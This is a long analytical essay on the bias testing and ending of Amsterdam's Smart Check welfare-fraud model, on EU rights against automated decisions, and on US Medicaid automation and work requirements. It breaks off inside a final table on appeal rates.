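Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker reviews each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed. A city official told *MIT Technology Review* that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong (also published by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

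The city wanted Smart Check to take over initial screening from caseworkers, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid must repay the excess.

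The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a newsroom that investigates such systems, found that Rotterdam's fraud model, by contrast, used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

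Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose calculations people can follow. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Here x₁ might be the applicant's assets and f₁ the curve for assets, while b is a constant and p is the risk score, between 0 and 1. (Such models can also include terms for pairs of inputs.) An official can see exactly how much each fact raised or lowered the score. This explanation is faithful because those contributions produced the score. It could help an applicant notice that the city had the wrong number of addresses for her. It would not show her whether people with many addresses make more errors. It is a separate question whether such explanations help people contest decisions.

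Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged and went to the enforcement department. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. A flag could therefore lead to an investigation, but not by itself to a rejection. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

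### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

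Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. The table gives four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

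The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were wrong more often.

The city decided to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An applicant who has done nothing wrong might care more about the third measure, the chance that the model flags an innocent applicant. The two measures differ so much here because so many applications in the data were worth investigating. The figures imply about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones. The city's choice was reasonable, because the two measures would be nearly the same among ordinary applicants, few of whom need investigating.

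If the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure of bias. But Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias on one measure then always increases it on another. A model that flagged exactly the right applications would have narrowed all four gaps in the table.

A gap can also widen without making anyone worse off. Suppose the city had removed enough wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants to bring their share down to 13.7 percent, and changed nothing else. The share of their flags that were wrong would have fallen from 33 to 28 percent while the Dutch figure stayed at 40 percent, so the gap on that measure would have grown.

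### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless the team could correct the bias, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 Western cases 1.25 times and each of the other 60 Western cases 0.83 times makes both groups add up to about 50. Swapping these weights for non-Western applicants gives them the same even split. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts which cases are worth investigating, so the trained model relies less on inputs that merely track nationality. The city shifted its weights in the same directions as in this invented example.

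In further tests, the new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. But the city hadn't checked how the model treated full-time parents. Before reweighting, it was more likely to wrongly flag them than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

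Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had written to warn officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Dividing people into narrower groups also leaves fewer people in each group to test, which makes unfairness harder to detect.

Reweighting also could not settle whether the past investigations were right. The city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. Reweighting offset some of the investigators' bias if they had been harsher on migrants, but it discarded some accurate information if migrants really made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. Nobody can tell from those same past judgments which explanation is true.

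### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register entry, but between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem.

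The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance of a problem in data where half the cases had one, the odds were 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7 percent of everyday applications have a problem, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 percent. Investigating someone at that probability makes sense only if a missed problem is more than ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the threshold would have been easy.

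The new biases are harder to explain, and some of the difference may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is about 22 percent more women, but the difference is 2.25 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily have produced it. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from the people in the training data.

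The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare them. These accounts may be compatible, because the register entry says that staff handled every application, but only after the model had labelled it. If so, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers comes from comparing it with their earlier work. The city could have made a fairer comparison by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers who did not see the model's label.

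### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. This was reasonable, because 1,600 applications were too few to rule out modest bias in any system. But the city would have been testing the model on people who needed the money, with no sign yet that it was better than the staff. The city estimated that it had already spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

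The decision returned applicants to caseworkers whose biases the city had also measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought the city had avoided confronting this problem by treating the old process as the neutral option. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, proposed a better way to test whether bias influenced enforcement, by adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can show how often people in each group make errors when nobody has singled them out. The letter also reported 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how staff treated people. Since 2020, only four such complaints had the word "discrimination" in their recorded subject, but the city did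 not categorise the complaints further, so this is poor evidence that discrimination was rare.

### The Participation Council's objections

Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City employees first presented Smart Check to them in the autumn of 2021. In response to their comments, the city used fewer inputs and removed age. But the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

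A low rate of fraud is a good reason to set a high threshold. It is a weaker reason to reject the model, because caseworkers already screened every application and investigated many innocent people. But Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the council had always regarded this existing process as discriminatory. A model that passed every bias test would not have answered the objections of van der Vliet and other advocates, who wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

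De Koning replied that the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable after the childcare case, and he did not address whether the checks were proportionate. Officials could argue more convincingly that there was evidence of bias among caseworkers and that Smart Check might reduce needless investigations. They had also obtained approval from the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte.

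The Participation Council could influence the design but not the decision to proceed. Elected city council members had little more say, since they learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city's research website later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check (openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*) but did not mention that the Participation Council had asked the city to stop.

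In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly (City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024)). The proposal to abolish it came roughly two weeks after the pilot ended, but nothing in the decision connects the two. A year later the city set up a successor under City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city's executive must expressly consider the new body's advice if it arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. The city says it excludes former members of the old council to give others a turn.

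### Contesting a decision and contesting a system

An applicant whom the city turns down can object and then appeal, but winning may not change how the city screens anyone else. The Participation Council was contesting whether the city should use Smart Check at all. Amsterdam's rules separate these two kinds of challenge. The new advisory body can comment on policies and projects, even if not asked, but not on individual complaints or objections.

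Appeals alone would probably not have revealed the bias in Smart Check. If the model wrongly flagged a woman and investigators then cleared her, she lost time and privacy but still received her benefit, so she had no rejection to appeal. She also couldn't tell from her own case whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Someone had to compare results across groups, and someone with authority over the project had to act on them.

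A right to appeal may also do little to win over people who object to the system itself. In a study of benefit recipients' views on AI, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition (Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*). This is evidence about acceptance, but the recipients' position is coherent, because someone who thinks the city should not profile her at all has no reason to be satisfied with a way to correct her profile.

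### What the city's openness made possible

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the model's code and documents in January 2023, and the city provided them immediately. In other investigations, its reporters had spent more than a year fighting for similar material. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals. The totals covered eight demographic categories in the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports used them to discover the bias against parents.

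The arrangement was apparently the first of its kind, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The arrangement did not fully meet Appel and colleagues' standard for public evidence, because the journalists had to trust the city's totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, outsiders learned far more about Smart Check's errors than the challengers in Clark County learned about the signature software's. Amsterdam cooperated when it was confident that its model was fair. A city that expected embarrassing results might refuse, so a regulator or court should be able to order the same tests.

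### European rights to contest and to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Dutch law makes no exception to this restriction for decisions based solely on profiling, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026).

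This rule would clearly apply to Robodebt's automated demands, but Smart Check is a harder case because employees were involved between the flag and the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that knew how the score worked would not have had to explain it, and the bank would have been unable to.

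By the same reasoning, a welfare flag might count as a decision if staff almost always followed it and the investigation was burdensome enough. The Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that using software to select files for staff to examine is not a fully automated decision if five conditions are met. Agencies must test for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals. The selection may lead to legal effects only after meaningful human involvement, and it may have no other significant effects. If a decision follows, the person must be able to learn that software selected her file.

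Smart Check might have failed the condition about other significant effects, because a home visit or a delayed payment can do real harm. Whether the human involvement was meaningful depends partly on how often the first employee declined to investigate a flagged application, a figure the city's register entry does not include.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior reported in June 2026 that an employee always examined a case before any decision in the public bodies researchers had studied. But the decisions did not mention that software had helped select the person, though some bodies were working on this. The bodies also said they did not keep the selections, which the ministry regarded as protection against further harm. Not keeping them prevents an old flag from being used against someone later, but it also destroys the evidence that person would need to show why officials investigated them.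 An agency could keep the record for the appeal period and bar staff from using it for anything else.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of which personal data the check used and how. Giving her only a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's rights.

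Smart Check's designers could easily have given such an explanation. But the right to one mainly covers decisions under Article 22, so if an employee's involvement keeps a system outside that article, the applicant may have no right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Public authorities' systems for assessing eligibility for essential benefits are on the high-risk list, so a model like Smart Check would probably qualify. The article would help a person whose application the city rejected more than someone it investigated and cleared.

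The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, affects both laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the AI part postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the eligibility systems on the list. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so an applicant who invoked it in late 2026 might hear that no system yet counts as high-risk.

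The part on the GDPR has moved more slowly. The Commission proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition and its limited exceptions with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In mid-July the proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament, with decisions due after the summer (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026). Until they adopt a change, the existing Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it still apply.

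The AI amendment also created a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Dutch agencies had been unsure when they could do this. Without data on ethnicity, an agency can't directly check whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another.

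## Medicaid eligibility and care decisions in the United States

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. States run it under federal rules, and the federal government pays much of the cost. Each state decides who is eligible, and the state or a private insurer it hires then decides which care each person gets. Software now helps with both decisions. In Arkansas, an algorithm directly set how many hours of help a disabled person got at home, whereas Amsterdam's model could only send an applicant to an investigator.

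### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how much help people needed with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. The state then gave that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used the answers to put each person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours of help. The algorithm simply automated rules that people had written.

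Colin Lecher described the results for The Verge in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. Only about 60 of the assessment answers affected the result, and a score of three instead of four on a few of them could mean dozens fewer hours of help a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

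Lawsuits exposed errors that no single recipient could have found. A vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes. The state had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their care hours.

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas, later founded the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. He told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, it had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked, and De Liban eventually worked it out himself.

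A nurse could explain why she had scored someone's mobility as a three, but not how the software used that score. To contest a cut in care hours, a recipient needed her own assessment answers, the rules that sorted her into a group and the hours assigned to each group. Even then, she might have shown only that the software had correctly applied a bad rule. The state argued that the algorithm was more objective than nurses, whose judgements could vary. The algorithm probably was more consistent, but it also repeated the same error for everyone with cerebral palsy.

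In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, finding that the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it. The recipients won the order without having to prove how many hours of care each needed.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

Tennessee automated the earlier decision about who qualifies for Medicaid. Deloitte and other contractors built the system, which cost more than $400 million. The system, also plain automation, collects information about a person's income and household and applies the eligibility rules. People who had lost coverage sued in 2020.

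Federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for the plaintiffs in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024). He found that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The system often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and produced wrong eligibility decisions. Medicaid's income limits depend on household size, so a mother wrongly listed as living alone may seem to earn too much to qualify.

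Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. Unlike the four women in Michigan's *Cahoo* case, the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of others in their position, so the court could examine the whole system. But the ruling came more than four years after the lawsuit, a long time for people to go without health insurance.

### What the new work requirements ask people to prove

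A budget law passed in 2025 will make eligibility harder to check. Under the law, 44 states must impose work requirements on certain adults aged 19 to 64, mostly people covered through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion. Nearly 20 million people had this coverage in 2025 (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026).

From 1 January 2027, these adults must show that they spend at least 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. They can also combine these activities or show a monthly income of at least $580, which equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone who earns $15 an hour can qualify with about 39 hours of work a month.

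The law exempts pregnant women, parents of young children, people caring for a disabled person, people with disabilities and those who are "medically frail", among others, from Medicaid work requirements. The federal rule issued in June 2026 defines "medically frail" more narrowly than the law does, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. For the first year, states may accept a person's word that they are exempt, but at least six want documents immediately (Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher*, 2026). In those states, someone too ill to work may need a doctor to confirm it but be unable to afford the visit.

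States must check people when they apply and every six months afterwards, whereas they used to renew coverage once a year. More frequent checks create more chances for error. If each check wrongly ended an eligible person's coverage 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful loss in three years would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 percent,

compared with about 6 percent for three annual checks. In practice the risk would be concentrated on people with irregular work or unstable addresses, who may lose coverage repeatedly.

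In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, gave states the option to wait until July 2027 before denying or ending anyone's coverage for failing the work requirement. States must still start checking people in January. They have until 11 December to decide whether to wait. About a dozen have said they will, while Iowa, whose requirement began on 1 December, will not. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirements altogether.

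### Where the evidence comes from

The law requires states to use reliable information they already have before asking people for paperwork. State wage records, unemployment records and Social Security data can show that someone earns enough. Other benefit programmes may already have confirmed that the person works, and medical claims can identify some people who are frail.

Hours are harder to verify. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) describes The Work Number, a database owned by the credit bureau Equifax, as the main source for verifying them. The database is expensive to search, has known errors and is difficult for workers to correct. Drivers for delivery apps and other contractors are often missing from employment databases. The guide, written by advocates and technologists, recommends that states check income first,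 so that many people don't need their hours verified.

It also recommends that every notice name the data sources the state used. If a letter says only that someone did not meet the requirement, she can't tell whether the state found no record of her job or found a record with the wrong wages. She would need a payslip to fix the first problem and might have to correct a private company's database to fix the second.

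Some states want to use AI to help with the extra work created by Medicaid work requirements. Six agencies have committed to using it and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, which summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy. Possible uses include reading scanned payslips, finding people who qualify for exemptions and answering applicants' questions through chatbots. Nearly 50 companies have told the federal government that they want to build tools for these requirements.

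Most of the work may go to companies that states already use. Thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors, partly because they have little time. Sixteen of those states use a company whose earlier eligibility software made errors that prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

### Losing coverage over paperwork

In a procedural termination, someone loses coverage because she did not complete the paperwork, without the agency finding that she was ineligible. The agency's letter may have gone to an old address, she may have uploaded the wrong document, or she may have ignored the letter because she knew she no longer qualified.

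The first results come from Nebraska, which started early, applying the work requirement to new applicants on 1 May 2026 and to existing members from 1 July. At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it by the time the state released its first figures, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Of the members who lost coverage at renewal, 92 percent had not supplied information the state requested.

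Joan Alker, who directs the Georgetown center, concluded that most people lost coverage because of red tape, not because they failed to work. The data don't fully support this, because some of the people who didn't answer may not have been working. The 92 percent figure shows that the state rarely established that a person it removed was ineligible, but it doesn't measure how many were eligible.

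The number of losses is also uncertain. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained. Some probably earned too much or were ineligible for other ordinary reasons, but if all of them had failed because of the work requirement, the total would be about five times as high.

Nebraska renewed coverage for 2,449 people because they met the work requirement. Of these, 97 percent qualified by earning at least $580 a month. Only about 73 people qualified in another way, such as by studying or volunteering. Either few people in the programme do these things without earning that much, or many who do could not prove it.

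Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said that the state reviews every denial several times before sending it (Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, 2026). These reviews can catch a document filed under the wrong name. But if a person's payslip never arrived, a second and third reviewer will find the same gap in the file and approve the denial. To learn whether the person was eligible, a reviewer would have to look outside the file, for example by calling the person or their employer.

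### How many people may lose coverage

National projections vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034 (Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports other estimates that 3 million to 8.6 million people will lose coverage by 2028, including about 30,000 in Nebraska. Before it offered states the delay, the federal government projected 2.3 million fewer Medicaid members in fiscal year 2027.

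None of these totals separates people who don't meet the requirement from people who meet it but can't prove it. Supporters expect the requirement to push people towards work and save the federal government more than $300 billion over ten years. They could see some of the coverage losses as a sign that the policy is working. Opponents cite research on earlier work requirements, which did not increase employment and caused many people to lose coverage because they did not know about the rules or could not manage the paperwork.

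The same law tightened work rules for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. National participation fell by 14 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulties in carrying out the new rules. This is a warning for Medicaid, since neither the law nor people's circumstances explain why Arizona's drop was so much larger.

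### The case for automating the checks

Automation can spare people paperwork. Gonshorowski estimated that Nebraska could use income and health data to confirm 74 percent of people automatically (Becker's, *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*). In a hypothetical state with 100,000 people to check, the other 26,000 would have to send documents. If one in five of those were eligible but failed to send the right documents, 5,200 eligible people would lose coverage. Raising automatic confirmation to 90 percent would reduce that number to 2,000 if that share stayed the same. The real gain might be smaller, because the people hardest to find in databases may also have the most trouble with forms.

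Mello and Nagireddy argue that AI could approve eligible people at scale and leave staff more time for difficult cases. They think language models are good at finding a specific fact in a messy document, such as the wages on a scanned payslip, and can refer unclear documents to a person. They are more cautious about medical frailty, which depends on whether a condition "significantly impairs" someone's ability to work. This distinction is sensible because a second person can easily check the wages on a payslip, while two doctors might disagree about frailty.

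Human staff also make many mistakes and can be very slow. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) examines unemployment insurance and food assistance, which state staff administer in much the same way as Medicaid. For much of 2020, more than a third of unemployment applicants waited over a month for benefits. In 2023, states mishandled or failed to properly explain nearly half of their denials of food assistance. Not everyone denied was eligible, but the figure weakens the case for leaving the system as it is.

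Ho and his co-authors conclude that agencies should have to measure how well both people and software perform. They reason that courts must weigh the risk of error under *Mathews*, and an agency that has never measured its error rate can only guess at that risk. They also point out that a few plaintiffs can't monitor a system that decides millions of cases, which fairly describes what happened in Arkansas and Tennessee.

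### The case against

De Liban told Axios that he sympathises with officials who want efficiency, but that they should vet these tools properly or use simpler technology. This is a modest request, since Arkansas could easily have seen the cuts to people with cerebral palsy if it had run the algorithm on its existing caseload before adopting it.

The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub supports automatic confirmation from reliable data but advises states not to let AI make decisions. When data are missing, it prefers that states accept a person's own statement. *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports a survey in which 29 of 43 states planned to accept such statements. Someone who isn't working could lie, but a state could check a random sample of statements at far less cost than demanding documents from everyone.

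The advocates also want an "off switch" that lets a state stop terminating coverage as soon as it discovers a serious error. They want vendors' contracts to define errors broadly, so that a company can't charge extra to repair its own mistakes. Georgia's experience supports their concern about cost. By March 2025, the state had spent more than $54 million on administering its existing Medicaid work programme, mostly on contractors. That was two-thirds of the programme's total spending.

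Federal penalties create another problem, which better software could make worse. From 2029, a state will lose money if its eligibility error rate exceeds 3 percent, counting only errors that keep ineligible people enrolled. Under the cost rule for weighing false acceptances against false rejections, a state penalized only for false acceptances has a false-rejection cost (C_R) of zero, which raises the probability of eligibility required for acceptance to 1. An agency that cared only about the penalty would therefore remove anyone whose eligibility was uncertain.

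State officials have other reasons to keep eligible people covered, so few would go that far. But a state could tune a predictive model to avoid the penalty more precisely than it could by instructing thousands of caseworkers. Mello and Nagireddy say states should set these thresholds themselves rather than leave them to vendors, and should try above all to avoid wrongful removals. Counting both kinds of error in the federal penalty would make that advice easier to follow.

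### Software that may approve but not deny

One proposed safeguard lets software approve a request by itself but requires a qualified person to authorise any denial. Clark County had a similar rule for its signature software, which could accept a ballot but not reject one. In June 2026 the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, recommended this safeguard for prior authorisation, in which a doctor must get an insurer's approval before providing certain care.

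MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends requiring a person with suitable expertise to review any case in which a state or insurer would refuse care, or approve less than the doctor requested, as medically unnecessary. The reviewer would have to base the decision on that patient's needs. Federal rules already require "an individual" to make such decisions for private Medicaid plans, but they don't mention software. No equivalent rule exists for care that states pay for directly, so MACPAC wants the government to write one.

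MACPAC gives several reasons. A programming error can affect many people at once, and one advocate reported that a coding mistake had led a state to deny care to many patients. A model trained on privately insured patients may also misjudge Medicaid patients, who often have more complex needs. State laws also differ, so a single federal standard would be simpler for companies that work in several states.

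There is little direct evidence on how automation affects wrongful denials. A Senate investigation found that at least one insurer in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, denied a larger share of requests for care after a hospital stay while it was automating its process. Its denial rate rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Other changes could explain the rise, and MACPAC found no study comparing wrongful denials with and without automation.

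Even so, the rule makes sense because a wrong denial can do more harm than a wrong approval. Refusing a needed scan can leave a cancer untreated, while approving an unnecessary one wastes money. Fast approvals also help patients, and one vendor reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. The rule should cost little. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to have no effect on direct federal Medicaid spending, and the states and insurers MACPAC interviewed said that people already review all their medical denials.

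If those interviews are accurate, the recommendation would prevent few of today's denials. It would mainly stop insurers from dropping human review later and give patients a clear rule to cite if they did. MACPAC also wants insurers to tell states how they use automation, since no state it interviewed routinely monitored this. Without that information, a state might not notice a faulty tool until denials had risen sharply.

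Under the approve-only rule, software can quickly approve a patient with a complete file, but a patient whose records are split among clinics with incompatible systems waits for a reviewer. One state official told MACPAC that Medicaid patients may have fewer electronic health records than other people. False approvals need a separate audit, because a patient has no reason to complain about getting care she didn't need.

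### When sign-off becomes a formality

MACPAC acknowledges that reviewers may not examine cases thoroughly, and that the way cases are presented may encourage them to agree with the software. A doctor who receives 240 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. She could satisfy the rule by clicking "authorise" 240 times, and a patient who appealed would learn only that a qualified person had approved the denial.

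It is hard to tell from how often reviewers overrule the software whether they are checking its decisions carefully. If they reverse 1 percent of proposed denials, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. An insurer could find out by mixing in some proposed denials that independent doctors had already judged should be approved, and counting how many the reviewers reversed.

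The recommendation also leaves out decisions about who is eligible for Medicaid, including procedural terminations. The *Use Case Best Practice Guide* from the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid, an industry and government working group, would extend the principle to these decisions. It tells states to prohibit fully automated denials and removals, and never to let software treat missing data as a reason to deny. Reviewers should be able to see the underlying information, overrule the software and record their reasons.

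The ban on treating missing data as a reason to deny is especially useful, because a reviewer's signature adds little protection when the only question is whether a form arrived. Before denying anyone, the reviewer should have to search the state's other records and try to reach the person. This would take longer than signing, but confirming eligibility automatically would free some of that time.

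### How little appeals may correct

Appeals correct a wrongful denial only if the person appeals and then wins. Let a be the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, and s the share of those appellants who win. Appeals then correct a × s of the wrongful denials, and the share that stands is

1 − a × s.

Current national appeal and reversal rates for the new work requirements don't exist yet, so the rates in the table are invented.

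| Share of wrongly denied people who appeal | Wrongful denials that stand if 40% of them win | Wrongful denials that stand if 80% of them win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 92% |
| 25% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |

When few people appeal, better hearings correct few additional wrongful denials. If 10 percent appeal, doubling their success rate from 40 to 80 percent corrects another 4 percent of the wrongful denials. Raising the appeal rate from 10 to 50 percent, with the success rate still at 40 percent, would correct another 16 percent. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7 percent of fraud findings, which suggests that low appeal rates are realistic.

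The formula leaves out people who regain coverage by applying again. If 40 percent of the people whom appeals didn't help regained coverage this way, the share still without coverage in the table's 92 percent case would fall to about 55 percent. But the people who reapplied might have gone months without insurance, and the agency would probably never record its first decision as a mistake.

Agencies sometimes publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong. The table below illustrates the difference with two invented agencies that each deny 10,000 people. At both, 80 percent of appeals by wrongly denied people succeed, as do 10 percent of appeals by rightly denied people.

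| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly denied people who appeal | 300 | 200 |
| Rightly denied people who appeal | 180 | 180 |
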